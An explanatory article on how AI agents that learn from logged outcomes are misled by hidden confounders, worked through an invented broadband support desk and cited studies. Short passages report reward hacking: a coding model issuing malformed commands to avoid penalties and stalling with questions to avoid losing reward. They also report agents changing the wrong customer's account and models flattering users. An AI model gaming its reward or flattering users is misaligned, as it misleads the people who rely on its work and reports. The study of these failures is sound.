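# How AI agents learn from deployment outcomes whose causes they cannot see

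## What an agent sees of the cases it learns from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as words, such as looking up an order, issuing a refund or passing a customer to a person. Companies run agents in customer service, programming and office work, and many use what happens after one action to improve the next. A *deployment outcome* is what a company records after an agent acts on a real case, such as whether the customer contacts the company again. Agents also learn from similar records of cases that staff handled.

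Deployment outcomes take little extra effort to collect, because ordinary work produces them, and they come from real customers. But an outcome has several causes, and the agent may see only some of them. A *hidden variable* is a fact that affects the outcome but that the agent doesn't see. An agent unaware of a hidden variable can wrongly credit or blame its own action for the variable's effect, and it can become more confident in that mistake as it sees more cases.

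### One case, from request to recorded outcome

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells her broadband company that her connection has dropped for the third time this month and asks for compensation. The agent reads her message, her earlier chats, her contract and the company's help pages. It then passes the case to a member of staff, because staff there still decide who gets a goodwill credit (a small sum off the next bill as an apology).

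The staff member opens the account in an internal system and sees a flag for a line fault that needs an engineer. The agent's lookup tool does not return that field. She also knows an unwritten rule that staff usually withhold the credit on flagged accounts until the engineer has visited, because a credit closes the ticket, which removes it from the repair queue. So she apologises and gives no credit.

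Neither of them knows another relevant fact, which is that the customer had phoned two days earlier, waited twenty-five minutes and hung up. The phone system doesn't record callers' names when they hang up before anyone answers. Twelve days after the chat she writes again, and the company's software marks the case as a failure.

| Fact | Agent | Staff | Where it is on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message, earlier chats, contract | sees it | see it | customer records |
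| Account flag | does not see it | see it | internal system only |
| Rule about credits on flagged accounts | does not see it | know it | nowhere |
| Abandoned phone call | does not see it | do not see it | nowhere |
| Credit refused, customer came back | sees it | see it | outcome log |

The agent learns from the first and last rows, which show repeated outages, no credit, and a customer who came back. On this account, a credit would more likely have done harm, though those two rows alone suggest it would have helped.

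Working support desks have the same layers. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained a support agent for a bank's referral programme partly on old staff replies. They split 2,760 replies into 8,680 factual claims and had a second model check each claim against the documents and customer records the agent could access. About a quarter of the claims were not fully supported. Of these, roughly 1,130 depended on customer data that was missing or incomplete, 580 on general rules absent from the documents, and 480 on servicing practice, such as whether the bank would reconsider a decision. In one example, staff told customers that a status would update within 96 hours, but no document available to the agent gave that period until an editor added it.

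The one-quarter figure is rough and probably too high. In a sample of 100 examples, about a third of the gaps the checking model reported were false alarms, and it missed a tenth of the real ones. Staff error explains little of the figure, since manual review found staff mistakes in no more than about 5% of the examples inspected. Mostly, the staff were right and were using information the agent could not access.

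*From Questions to Decisions* (2026), a test of whether agents ask people for what they need, uses five kinds of hidden information: basic facts that nobody wrote down, sudden accidents, news that arrived after the records were made, system updates that the records do not yet reflect, and errors in the records. The unwritten credit rule is of the first kind. So are the undocumented exceptions to company policy described in *You’re Overlooking The Key To Customer Service Automation*, a post from the market-research firm Forrester, which says call transcripts often fail to capture them but gives no counts. The account flag fits none of the five kinds, because it is recorded, correct and up to date, but the agent has no access to it. Stoianov's group also found that some of the bank's records remain open only to human operators.

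### The causes behind the record

An agent sees only part of the state on which outcomes depend, a condition called *partial observability*. The missing part can be as small as one customer record. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines lookups that match two customers but show only one. Many agents changed the record they were shown. In a retail test of this situation, agents altered the wrong customer's account when the lookup returned that customer first. They did so less often when the lookup showed every match.

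We take three letters from *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026). *X* is the recorded context, here the customer's message and the account fields the agent can read. *A* is the action, credit or no credit. *Y* is the outcome, repeat contact or none. We add *U*, for unobserved, to represent the flag, which the agent's log does not record.

Each action *A* was chosen by someone or something, seldom at random. The *logging policy* is the people or system whose decisions produced the recorded data. At the broadband desk, it is the staff, who looked at the flag before they decided. When the choice of action depends on the case, comparing average outcomes can be misleading. Frauen and colleagues give the example of a router, a program that assigns each query to one of several language models. If the router sends the hard queries to the larger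 model, that model's average score can be worse even if it is the better model on any given query. Difficulty is then a *confounder*, a variable that influences both which action was taken and how the case turned out.

The support case has a causal diagram small enough to put in words, with an arrow wherever one thing influences another:

- account flag → credit given or refused
- account flag → repeat contact
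- credit given or refused → repeat contact
- abandoned phone call → repeat contact

The flag is a confounder because arrows run from it to both the credit and the repeat contact. The abandoned call is also hidden, but it is not a confounder, because nobody at the desk knew of it and it could not affect the decision about the credit. If the staff member had been able to see the call, and had been more generous to people who had waited in a queue, the call would have been a confounder for an agent that could not see it. The unwritten rule is the reason an arrow runs from the flag to the credit, but it has no arrow of its own. If staff dropped the rule and gave credits at random, that arrow would disappear, but the flag would still affect who writes back.

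### How an outcome changes later behaviour

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts methods by which part of the agent changes with experience: the model or the context it reads, including instructions and long-term memory. A support-desk agent can learn by four such routes, and the outage case would leave a different trace through each.

An agent can learn through updates to its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the software company Cursor does this for its coding model. Cursor gives users a version, converts their reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely, runs regression tests and releases the result. It can do this every five hours. The signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions. Training on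 the outage case this way would make the model very slightly less likely to refuse a credit, and nobody could later identify where in the model that change lies.

**Writing lessons to memory.** A *lesson* is a rule that an agent writes from a past run and reads before later ones, while its weights stay the same. In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), the agent can learn from as little as one bit after each task, success or failure, and it writes its lessons in the form "when this, then that". After a failure it may only write down what to avoid, because it cannot verify what would have worked. From the outage case it could write "when a customer reports repeated outages, do not refuse a credit", which follows this restriction but is bad advice for a flagged account. Lessons from the single bit raised the success rate on a set of simulated banking tasks to 1.6 times that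 of the same agent without memory. In that test, though, a program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so the verdicts contained no error, whereas verdicts based on repeat contact are much less reliable.

**Editing prompts or rules.** A prompt is the standing instructions that the model reads before it starts. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed customer-service system whose operators replay past conversations. People and AI reviewers work out where each failure arose, such as in the search for a help article or the final choice of answer. They then change the knowledge base, the prompts, the rules or the model that ranks search results, and test the change on conversations they had set aside. A human reviewer is the most likely to catch a hidden cause, provided that she opens the account in the internal system, because the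 agent's trace shows only what the agent saw.

**Imitating staff decisions.** This training also usually changes the model's weights, but the agent learns from what staff did, regardless of the outcome. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026) trained a model on logged screens and clicks from a support desk. The input included the last 30 chat messages, the customer profile, the procedure in progress and company announcements. The model then proposed actions, which operators accepted or corrected. Borovkov and colleagues note that operators also relied on tacit knowledge, which screen logs cannot capture. They estimate that 37.2% of rejections reflected an operator's preferences or optional steps rather than an error by the agent. From the outage case, an imitating agent would learn to refuse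 the credit but not what the refusal depended on.

### Chance, hidden causes and the wrong measure

Suppose two customers send the same complaint, both get a credit, and only one writes back. The difference may be due to chance, such as one of them being at home when the line failed again, or to a flag on one account that the agent cannot see. The agent cannot tell which explanation is right from a single pair of cases.

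Luck that has nothing to do with the action averages out as cases accumulate, so a thousand cases give a steadier estimate than ten. A confounder biases every batch in the same direction, so adding cases does not remove its effect. The abandoned call is a real cause of the outcome, but as long as it has no bearing on who gets a credit, it affects the comparison between credit and no credit just as luck would.

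A badly chosen success measure is a separate problem that filling in the missing facts does not fix. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) includes a test in which a service agent receives a memory of past results. In that memory, refunds succeeded 99.5% of the time and explaining the policy succeeded 2% of the time, where success meant a customer satisfaction score of at least 90. The customer in the test then asks only what the exchange policy is. No hidden variable is needed to explain these figures, because refunds may well please nearly everyone. But customer satisfaction is the wrong measure for a company that wants its agent to answer questions without giving away money.

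Cursor ran into two problems of this kind. Its engineers at first discarded examples in which the model issued a malformed command, so the model learned to issue malformed commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. Later, the model put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward, and more information about the user would not have helped.

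Support desks also have to choose what to measure. Stoianov and colleagues count the conversations that close without a human operator, but they track repeat contact within 48 hours separately, because a conversation can close without the problem being solved. Repeat contact can also miss unsolved problems, because customers who have given up don't get in touch again.

A *knowledge gap* is the performance an agent loses because it lacks information that others have. For example, an agent has a knowledge gap if it gives a credit on a flagged account because it has no way to learn about the flag. A *behaviour gap* is the performance an agent loses because it acts worse than its own information allows, as when it closes a ticket even though the customer has just written that an engineer is due on Thursday.

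Often an agent both lacks information and fails to ask for it in the same conversation. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) simulated complaints in which the customer reveals the story gradually. In 92% of conversations, one model, Qwen3-32B, made its first goodwill offer in its opening reply, without asking for more facts, when the customer had disclosed less than a fifth of the details. Agents did better when they had the whole story from the start, so missing information accounted for some of their poor performance.

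### The invented desk in numbers

The figures for the broadband desk are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose 30% of its accounts carry the flag that only staff can see. Success means no repeat contact within 30 days.

| Account | Share of all accounts | Share to which staff give a credit | Success with credit | Success without credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 70% | 90% | 85% | 80% |
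| Flagged | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% |

A credit helps a little on unflagged accounts because it soothes an annoyed customer, but it does harm on flagged accounts because it removes the fault from the repair queue. Flagged customers come back more often whatever the desk does.

The table rests on three assumptions. First, each account brings one case. Second, among accounts of the same kind, staff give or refuse credits for reasons unrelated to whether the customer will return, so each success rate is what the desk would get if it treated every account of that kind in that way. Third, the company wants fewer repeat contacts, so the measure is sound and any false conclusion must have another source. The agent's log has columns for the credit and repeat contact, but not for the flag.

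## Theory: why more data can strengthen a false conclusion

At the invented broadband desk, giving every customer a credit would lower success by 2.5 percentage points compared with giving nobody one. But to anyone who has only the agent's log, credits seem to raise success by 33.8 points, because 82.0% of cases ended without a repeat contact when staff gave a credit, compared with 48.2% when they refused one.

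### Two averages that look alike

The 82.0% is the success rate among customers whom staff picked for a credit. To choose well, the agent needs to know what the success rate would be if every customer with this complaint got one. Statisticians write the first as E[*Y* | *A* = credit], the average outcome among cases where the action was a credit. They write the second as E[*Y* | do(*A* = credit)], where "do" means somebody imposes the action on every case.

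With the invented rates, 10,000 cases divide as follows.

| Account | Cases with credit | Successes | Cases without credit | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged | 6,300 | 5,355 | 700 | 560 |
| Flagged | 300 | 60 | 2,700 | 1,080 |
| All | 6,600 | 5,415 (82.0%) | 3,400 | 1,640 (48.2%) |

The agent's log contains only the bottom row. To get the true averages, take the success rates for each kind of account and weight them by the 70% and 30% of accounts that are unflagged and flagged:

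- credit for everyone: 0.70 × 85% + 0.30 × 20% = 65.5%
- credit for no one: 0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 40% = 68.0%

The logged averages use the same success rates with different weights. Only 4.5% of the customers who got a credit had a flag (300 of 6,600), against 79.4% of those who did not (2,700 of 3,400). For any action *a* and hidden variable *U*, the error in the logged average is therefore

E[*Y* | *A* = *a*] − E[*Y* | do(*A* = *a*)] = Σ (success rate under *a* when *U* = *u*) × (share of *u* among cases that got *a* − share of *u* among all cases),

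where the sum runs over the values *u* that the hidden variable can take. Since the flag is either present or absent, the sum reduces to one product for each action:

- credit: (20% − 85%) × (4.5% − 30%) = +16.5 points
- no credit: (40% − 80%) × (79.4% − 30%) = −19.8 points

In the log, credits look 16.5 points better than they are, and refusals look 19.8 points worse. The two errors add up to 36.3 points, the difference between the true effect of −2.5 and the apparent effect of +33.8. Both errors would be zero if the flag did not influence repeat contact, or if staff gave credits to flagged and unflagged accounts at the same rate.

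Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, derives the shift in weights from Bayes' rule. The share of flagged accounts among credited customers is their overall share, multiplied by the credit rate for flagged accounts and divided by the credit rate for everyone: 30% × 10% ÷ 66% = 4.5%. Correcting the error this way requires the 10% credit rate for flagged accounts, which nobody can calculate from a log that doesn't record the flag.

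### A narrow interval around the wrong number

Sampling error is the part of an estimate's error that comes from having a limited number of cases. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two success rates extends on each side by

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*₀ ),

where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the success rates with and without a credit, and *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of cases. At the desk this half-width is about 6.1 points for 1,000 cases and 0.6 points for 100,000. The typical interval narrows from 27.7–39.9 points to 33.2–34.4. The true effect of −2.5 lies outside both, about 12 standard errors from the estimate at 1,000 cases and 117 at 100,000.

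With only 20 cases, the formula gives a margin of about 43 points either side. The formula is crude for so few cases, but an interval that wide would include −2.5 more often than not. An agent that knew little about credits after 20 cases would be almost certain of something false after 100,000. The formula works correctly, because the logged averages do differ by about 33.8 points, but the agent would be wrong to read that difference as the effect of a credit.

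Survey statisticians have measured the same kind of error in real data. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose. One survey recruited about 250,000 Facebook users a week. By May 2021 it overestimated uptake by 17 points, with a margin of error too small to see on a chart. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a list of addresses, was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 waves. In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people would have given.

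That survey's problem was who answered, whereas the desk's problem is who got a credit. The algebra is the same, because the desk learns how a customer responds to a credit only if staff give that customer one. Bradley and colleagues write the error of a survey average as a product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the answer given, *n* of *N* people are in the sample, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. For credits at the desk, the three terms are 0.485, 0.718 and 0.475, and their product is the same 16.5 points as before. The middle term shrinks only when the sample covers a larger *share* of the population. Staff give credits in 66% of cases whether the log holds a thousand cases or a million, so this term does not change as the log grows.

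*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026), a study of polling for the 2024 US presidential election, shows that the error, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the sample size if the sampled share and the correlation between being sampled and the outcome stay fixed. A hundred times more data then puts the truth ten times as many standard errors from the estimate.

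A large biased log can still be useful. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jin and Syrgkanis (2026) tested ways of choosing among 20 language models that had summarised news articles. They simulated four types of user, whose tastes affected both which model they used and how they rated its summary. They measured regret, which is how far the recommended model fell below the best one on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that used only the logged choices had a regret of 0.0128 with 2,000 records and 0.0123 with 20,000. In the runs with the smaller log, the regret of a method that used only randomly assigned models fell from 0.0170 with 20 records to 0.0121 with 200.

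Ten times more logged data therefore barely helped, but the log still did better than 20 randomised records because its bias was too small to worsen the choice of model much. The desk's 36.3-point bias is large enough to reverse the choice, and nobody could tell from the desk's log alone whether the bias was mild or severe.

### Three desks with the same log

*Identification* concerns whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an effect. Frauen and colleagues separate this from estimation, the task of getting a good answer from a limited sample. They give the example of a language model that grades answers and favours long ones. Without unbiased human grades, having the model grade more answers gives a more precise estimate of the biased score but doesn't show how useful the answers are to people.

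The desk's log does not identify the effect, because other desks with different effects could produce exactly the same log. The three desks below have the same share of flagged accounts, and their staff give credits at the same rates, but their success rates differ.

| | Desk A (the running example) | Desk B | Desk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflagged, credit | 85% | 82.0% | 86.0% |
| Unflagged, no credit | 80% | 48.2% | 100% |
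| Flagged, credit | 20% | 82.0% | 0% |
| Flagged, no credit | 40% | 48.2% | 34.8% |
| True average effect of a credit | −2.5 points | +33.8 points | −20.3 points |

At desk B the flag might be a billing mark unrelated to faults, in which case the logged difference is the true effect. At desk C credits do far more harm than at desk A. Yet apart from chance variation, all three desks would log the same results in 100,000 cases: 54,150 successes and 11,850 failures with a credit, and 16,400 successes and 17,600 failures without one. More cases would give more precise estimates of those four proportions, but the estimates would still be consistent with all three desks.

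Desk C is hard to believe, because no company has a group of customers who never write back, but that judgement relies on knowledge from outside the log. A staff member's remark that the flag means a line fault would count against desk B, and it too would come from outside the log.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) states the general result that, for a policy that must act on the recorded context *X* alone, an action's effect is generally not identifiable without further assumptions or other data if a variable missing from the data influenced both the logged action and its outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis add that, in their setting, no amount of logged data makes up for a lack of randomisation. Assumptions about how strongly the flag influences staff can bound the effect, and assigning credits at random can identify it.

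The problem is easier if the company kept the flag in its historical data but doesn't show it to the agent. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) studies this situation, in which a variable is available for analysis but not when the deployed policy acts. An analyst could join the flag to the old cases and find that credits add 5 points on unflagged accounts and subtract 20 on flagged ones. Weighting those effects by 70% and 30% gives an average of −2.5 points. The developers could then tell the agent that refusing credits is the better general rule when it can't see the flag.

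### Why standard checks pass

Companies that learn from logs often check the logs first. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) examines two such checks for recommender systems, which choose items such as songs or videos to show each user. Both checks can pass even when a hidden variable has badly biased the result.

The checks belong to *off-policy evaluation*, which uses records of one way of acting, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. A common method, inverse propensity scoring, weights each logged outcome by the new policy's probability of taking the logged action in that case, divided by the logging policy's probability of taking it. The logging policy's probability is called the propensity. Outcomes of actions that were unlikely under the logging policy therefore count for more.

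Two analysts use the 10,000 cases above to evaluate a policy of always giving a credit. The first knows about the flag, so she uses propensities of 90% for unflagged accounts and 10% for flagged ones. Her estimate is (5,355 ÷ 0.9 + 60 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 10,000, or 65.5%, which is correct. The second doesn't have the flag and can only count how often staff gave credits overall, so she uses 66% for every case. Her estimate is 5,415 ÷ 0.66 ÷ 10,000, or 82.0%, the same wrong number as the simple average.

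Checking that the weights average 1 does not reveal the wrong propensity. The average is (6,300 ÷ 0.9 + 300 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 10,000 = 1 with the correct propensities and 6,600 ÷ 0.66 ÷ 10,000 = 1 with the wrong one. Jeunen and London prove that this happens for any new policy when the analyst estimates propensities from the log and ignores the confounder. The estimated propensity is the true one averaged over the hidden variable, so it cancels when the analyst averages the weights.

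Another check compares the propensities with how often each action appears in the log. It always passes here because the analyst calculated the propensities from those frequencies. These checks are meant to catch other faults, such as wrongly recorded probabilities or actions that the logging policy never took.

Jeunen and London then simulated the consequences with two million records. Their system shows each user one of two items. The general item succeeds with 70% of all users. The niche item succeeds with every user in a minority group and with nobody else. The logging policy has access to each user's group and usually shows the better item for that group, but the log doesn't record the group. Because the minority is at most half of all users, the general item is the better choice if everyone is shown the same item.

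Suppose the minority is 40% of users and the logging policy picks the worse item 10% of the time. Most people who see the niche item are in the minority, so its logged success rate is about 86%. If everyone saw it, the rate would be 40%. In the simulations, inverse propensity scoring with estimated propensities wrongly preferred the niche item when the logging policy's error rate was too low. With a 40% minority, the set-up implies a threshold of about 22%. A higher error rate makes the comparison fairer because more people see the item that doesn't suit them.

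The experiment is deliberately simple and can't show how many real recommender systems have this problem. But it does show that passing the check is not evidence that there is no hidden confounder. Jeunen and London note that other tests exist, though these need extra data or assumptions about the confounder.

### When the agent's own data are fair

A hidden variable causes no confounding if it had no influence on the choice of action. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, gives the standard condition that the action may depend only on the recorded context and on chance that is independent of everything else, such as a coin toss. Suppose that instead of staff choosing who gets a credit, the agent decides by coin toss. About 30% of accounts will then be flagged in both groups, those with a credit and those without. The success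 rates in the log will be about 65.5% with a credit and 68.0% without, and the difference between them is the true difference.

More data now helps, as people expect. With 1,000 cases, the interval extends almost 6 points on each side of the estimate, so the agent can't tell whether credits help or harm. With 100,000 cases, it typically runs from about −3.1 to −1.9.

The agent doesn't have to assign credits at random. It can give more credits to customers who sound angrier, even if those customers are also more likely to have a line fault, as long as it records each customer's message and compares cases with similar messages. But among similar cases, it must give credits in some and refuse them in others. An agent that always refuses has no credited cases to compare with.

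Even with fair data, the agent can't tell which accounts carry the flag. Without that information, its best policy is to refuse everyone, which succeeds in 68.0% of cases. If it could see the flag, it could give credits only to unflagged accounts and succeed in 71.5%. The 3.5-point difference comes from not knowing the flag, and more outcome data of the same kind won't remove it.

Staff logs usually break Taufiq's condition because staff use information that nobody recorded. In his example, doctors prescribe a drug only to patients whose lab reports show a certain enzyme, but the dataset omits the reports. The drug makes those patients gain weight, so it appears from the data to cause weight gain in everyone, though it has no effect on people without the enzyme. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*,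 point out that automated systems at technology companies can also act on features that they do not log. Learning from an AI agent's own decisions can therefore carry the same risk. If the agent reads a whole conversation but logs only the complaint category, the rest of the conversation can become a confounder for anyone who trains on that log.

The table shows the desk's apparent effect under five ways of producing the log. The success rate for each kind of account is the same in all five.

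| How the log came about | Success with credit | Success without credit | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff decide, using the flag | 82.0% | 48.2% | +33.8 points |
| Agent tosses a coin | 65.5% | 68.0% | −2.5 points |
| Agent tosses a coin, but staff cancel every credit on a flagged account | 85.0% | 61.5% | +23.5 points |
| Agent tosses a coin, but receives only unflagged accounts | 85.0% | 80.0% | +5.0 points |
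| Agent tosses a coin, but half of the flagged customers it refuses vanish from its log | 65.5% | 72.9% | −7.4 points |

**Staff overrides.** In the third row the agent chooses at random, but the final action still depends on the flag. Every flagged account ends up in the group without a credit and lowers that group's success rate. The company could instead compare cases by what the agent *proposed*, which was random. Cases where it proposed a credit would then succeed 71.5% of the time, and cases where it proposed a refusal would succeed 68.0% of the time. That comparison is fair, but it measures the effect of the agent proposing credits while staff stop the harmful ones, so it doesn't show that the agent could give credits unsupervised.

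**Selective routing.** If the company sends flagged accounts straight to staff, the agent correctly learns that credits help the customers it sees. But if the company sent the agent every account, applying that lesson to the flagged ones would make their outcomes 20 points worse. Routing also distorts comparisons between the agent and staff, as in the earlier router example, because staff handle all the line faults.

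**Filtered records.** The last row concerns cases that disappear from the records after the agent acts. A refused customer might ask for a supervisor, and the company might then move the case to a different system. Here the customers who disappear had a poor chance of success, so refusing credits looks better than it is. The agent learns the right general rule but overestimates its benefit threefold. A filter that instead removed failures after credits could bias the result toward giving credits.

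### Several decisions in a row

In many cases, an agent makes several choices. It may ask for details, offer a credit, book an engineer and then decide whether to close the ticket. The condition for fair data is then *sequential ignorability*, which means that at every step, among cases with the same recorded history, the action must be unrelated to how the case would turn out under each possible choice.

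Even slight hidden confounding can compound quickly over a sequence of decisions. Namkoong and colleagues construct an example in which the actions have no effect and a hidden variable, present in half of cases, fully determines success. If the logging policy picks action 1 two-thirds of the time at each step when the variable is present, and one-third of the time when it is absent, then after one step, cases with action 1 succeed 67% of the time. Each further choice of action 1 doubles the odds that the variable is present. After five steps, cases where the policy always chose action 1 succeed about 97% of the time, against 3% for cases where it never did. An infinite log would show the same gap, even though the true success rate is 50% whatever actions are taken.

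The problem is less severe if only one decision depends on hidden information. Namkoong's group gives the example of treating sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Unrecorded illnesses may affect whether doctors give antibiotics when a patient arrives, while later treatment follows standard protocols based on recorded measurements. A support desk could be similar if staff look at the account flag once, when they decide whether to give a credit, and then follow a written procedure.

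Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2020), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, tested a larger case by simulating doctors who made four treatment decisions per patient. Both treatment and outcome depended on the doctors' mood and their impression of the patient, which the evaluation method couldn't observe directly. With ten million patient histories from a typical simulated environment, importance sampling (the sequence version of inverse propensity scoring) ranked a worse policy above the doctors' own once this hidden influence exceeded 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. By deliberately searching, the researchers also found an environment in which the method stayed unbiased despite the confounding.

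Bruns-Smith also notes that when hidden variables persist, many evaluation methods remain biased even if the actions were random. Persistent variables differ from hidden events that occur afresh at each step, such as an unexpected rise in oil prices. A line-fault flag persists because it stays on the account until an engineer visits. Suppose the agent decides every credit by coin toss, but the evaluation method predicts each outcome only from the customer's latest message and the latest action. Two earlier failures would make a line fault more likely, but the method would ignore them. Importance sampling is an exception because it reweights the whole sequence and doesn't assume that the latest message contains everything relevant from the past.

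## Theory: how acting on a false belief removes the evidence against it

Suppose the invented broadband desk now lets the agent decide every credit. From the staff's log, which the hidden flag has biased, the agent has learned that credits succeed in 82.0% of cases and refusals in 48.2%. It always takes the action with the better average so far. The mix of accounts stays the same, and the agent still can't see the flag.

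### The desk run forward

1. The agent gives every customer a credit, because 82.0% beats 48.2%.
2. Of the next 10,000 cases, about 6,550 end without a repeat contact, or 65.5%. The rate is lower than in the log because flagged accounts, which staff usually refused, now get credits too.
3. The agent lowers its estimate for credits. If it pools the new cases with the 6,600 credited cases in the staff's log, the estimate falls to 72.1%. With more cases it approaches 65.5%.
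4. The estimate for refusals stays at 48.2%, because the agent has refused nobody.
5. Credits still look better, so the agent returns to the first step.

Refusing everyone would succeed in 68.0% of cases. The agent therefore loses about 25 successes in every 1,000 cases for as long as it runs. It can learn an action's true average only while it keeps taking that action. A written lesson such as "never refuse a credit" would have the same effect as the frozen 48.2%.

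An analyst could learn more from the disappointing 65.5% success rate than the agent does. Staff would have given credits to 66% of these customers, and in the log such customers succeeded 82.0% of the time. For the overall rate to be 65.5%, the other 34% must have succeeded only 33.4% of the time with a credit. Customers like these succeeded 48.2% of the time when staff refused them a credit, so the staff were right to refuse. The analyst can work this out without seeing the flag, provided that the mix of customers is unchanged.

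Even so, neither dataset shows how the 66% would have fared without a credit. The analyst can tell that the staff's choices were better than crediting everyone, but not whether refusing everyone would also be better.

### Beliefs that fit their own results

Economists have studied this kind of trap in games. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes an equilibrium in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would follow a move that nobody makes. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) also credits Pierpaolo Battigalli, who introduced the idea independently in 1987.

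The agent's own results contradicted its first belief about credits, the 82.0% figure, so that belief was not self-confirming. Its revised belief is self-confirming because credits succeed 65.5% of the time, as the agent now believes, and it never tests its figure for refusals.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a learner that always takes its best guess can get stuck like this. Their learner chooses repeatedly among several actions. It knows a list of possible sets of success rates, one of which is true. A *decoy* is a false set whose best action is really an inferior one, and which gives the correct success rate for that action. The agent's revised belief fits this definition:

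| | Credit | No credit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 65.5% | 68.0% | no credit |
| Agent's revised belief (a decoy) | 65.5% | 48.2% | credit |

If the list contains a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each action, it has some chance of taking the inferior action forever. If there is no decoy, the learner's total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For example, an agent that knew the desk's two success rates added up to 133.5% could work out the 68.0% from the 65.5% without refusing anybody, but support desks seldom have that kind of knowledge.

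In this theorem, the learner gets stuck through bad luck in fair trials, such as the better action failing the first time, and the chance of this may be very small. At the desk, the agent is stuck from the start because the staff's log is biased, and a larger log would strengthen its false belief about refusals.

Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study an agent with a causal model, meaning beliefs about which things affect which. They call it a *steady state* when the agent's action is the best one according to its beliefs and the results of that action leave those beliefs unchanged. In one of their examples, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun won't rise otherwise.

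| | Tribe's prediction | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Ritual | sunrise | sunrise |
| No ritual | no sunrise | sunrise |

The tribe expects a payoff of 9 from performing the ritual and 0 from skipping it, so it performs the ritual. The sun then rises, as both the false model and the true one predict, so the tribe has no reason to change its mind. If the tribe skipped the ritual once, the sun would still rise, which would refute the false model. But the tribe is certain of its model, so it expects to learn nothing by skipping, however much it cares about the future.

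The desk agent would need more evidence than the tribe. One refused customer not writing back is consistent with a success rate of 48.2%, so the agent would have to refuse many customers before it could see its mistake.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a related theory to language models in *Epistemic Traps*. In their theory, an agent with no correct model of the world available to it settles on whichever model best fits the data its own actions produce. They argue that a language model can keep flattering users in this way because it can't distinguish approval from accuracy, and they report matching behaviour in six model families. Their experiments concern flattery, fabrication and deception, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that learn from case records.

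### Outcomes missing from the record

Each case shows the outcome of only the action taken. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) examines settings, such as bail, where people's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A court learns whether a defendant would fail to appear only if the judge releases that defendant. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model that predicts well for them may predict badly for those whom judges kept in jail.

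At the desk, outcomes are also missing more often for some kinds of account than for others. The staff's log lacks the outcome with a credit for 10% of unflagged accounts and 90% of flagged ones. It lacks the outcome without a credit for 90% of unflagged accounts and 10% of flagged ones. Once the agent takes over, the outcome without a credit is missing for every new case.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve. One remedy, suggested in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), is to learn from decisions on which experts consistently agree, when there is reason to think they agree because of expertise. This would be difficult with the desk's log, because without the flag, staff seem to give credits to some customers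 and refuse others with the same complaint, although they are fairly consistent once the flag is known.

A successful intervention can also make a correct warning look false. Suppose the invented desk now gives no credits and has a program that warns staff about flagged accounts. Without help, 60% of these customers would write again. Staff phone each of them to give a date for the engineer's visit, and the call cuts that share to 20%, the same as for unflagged customers.

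In the log, customers with a warning now come back no more often than anyone else. An agent that judges warnings by whether the predicted contact followed would conclude that they are useless. Recording the phone calls wouldn't show whether the warnings help, because every customer with a warning gets a call. If the company dropped the warnings and the calls stopped, the desk's overall success rate would fall from 80% to 68%.

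### What can break the loop

The most direct remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action that looks inferior to learn about it. Suppose the agent refuses a credit at random in 5% of cases, accepting some risk to those customers. After about 2,000 cases it has 100 random refusals, of which about 68 succeed. The 95% interval for the success rate is roughly 59% to 77%, so the agent can reject its old figure of 48.2%, though it needs more cases to distinguish 68.0% from 65.5%.

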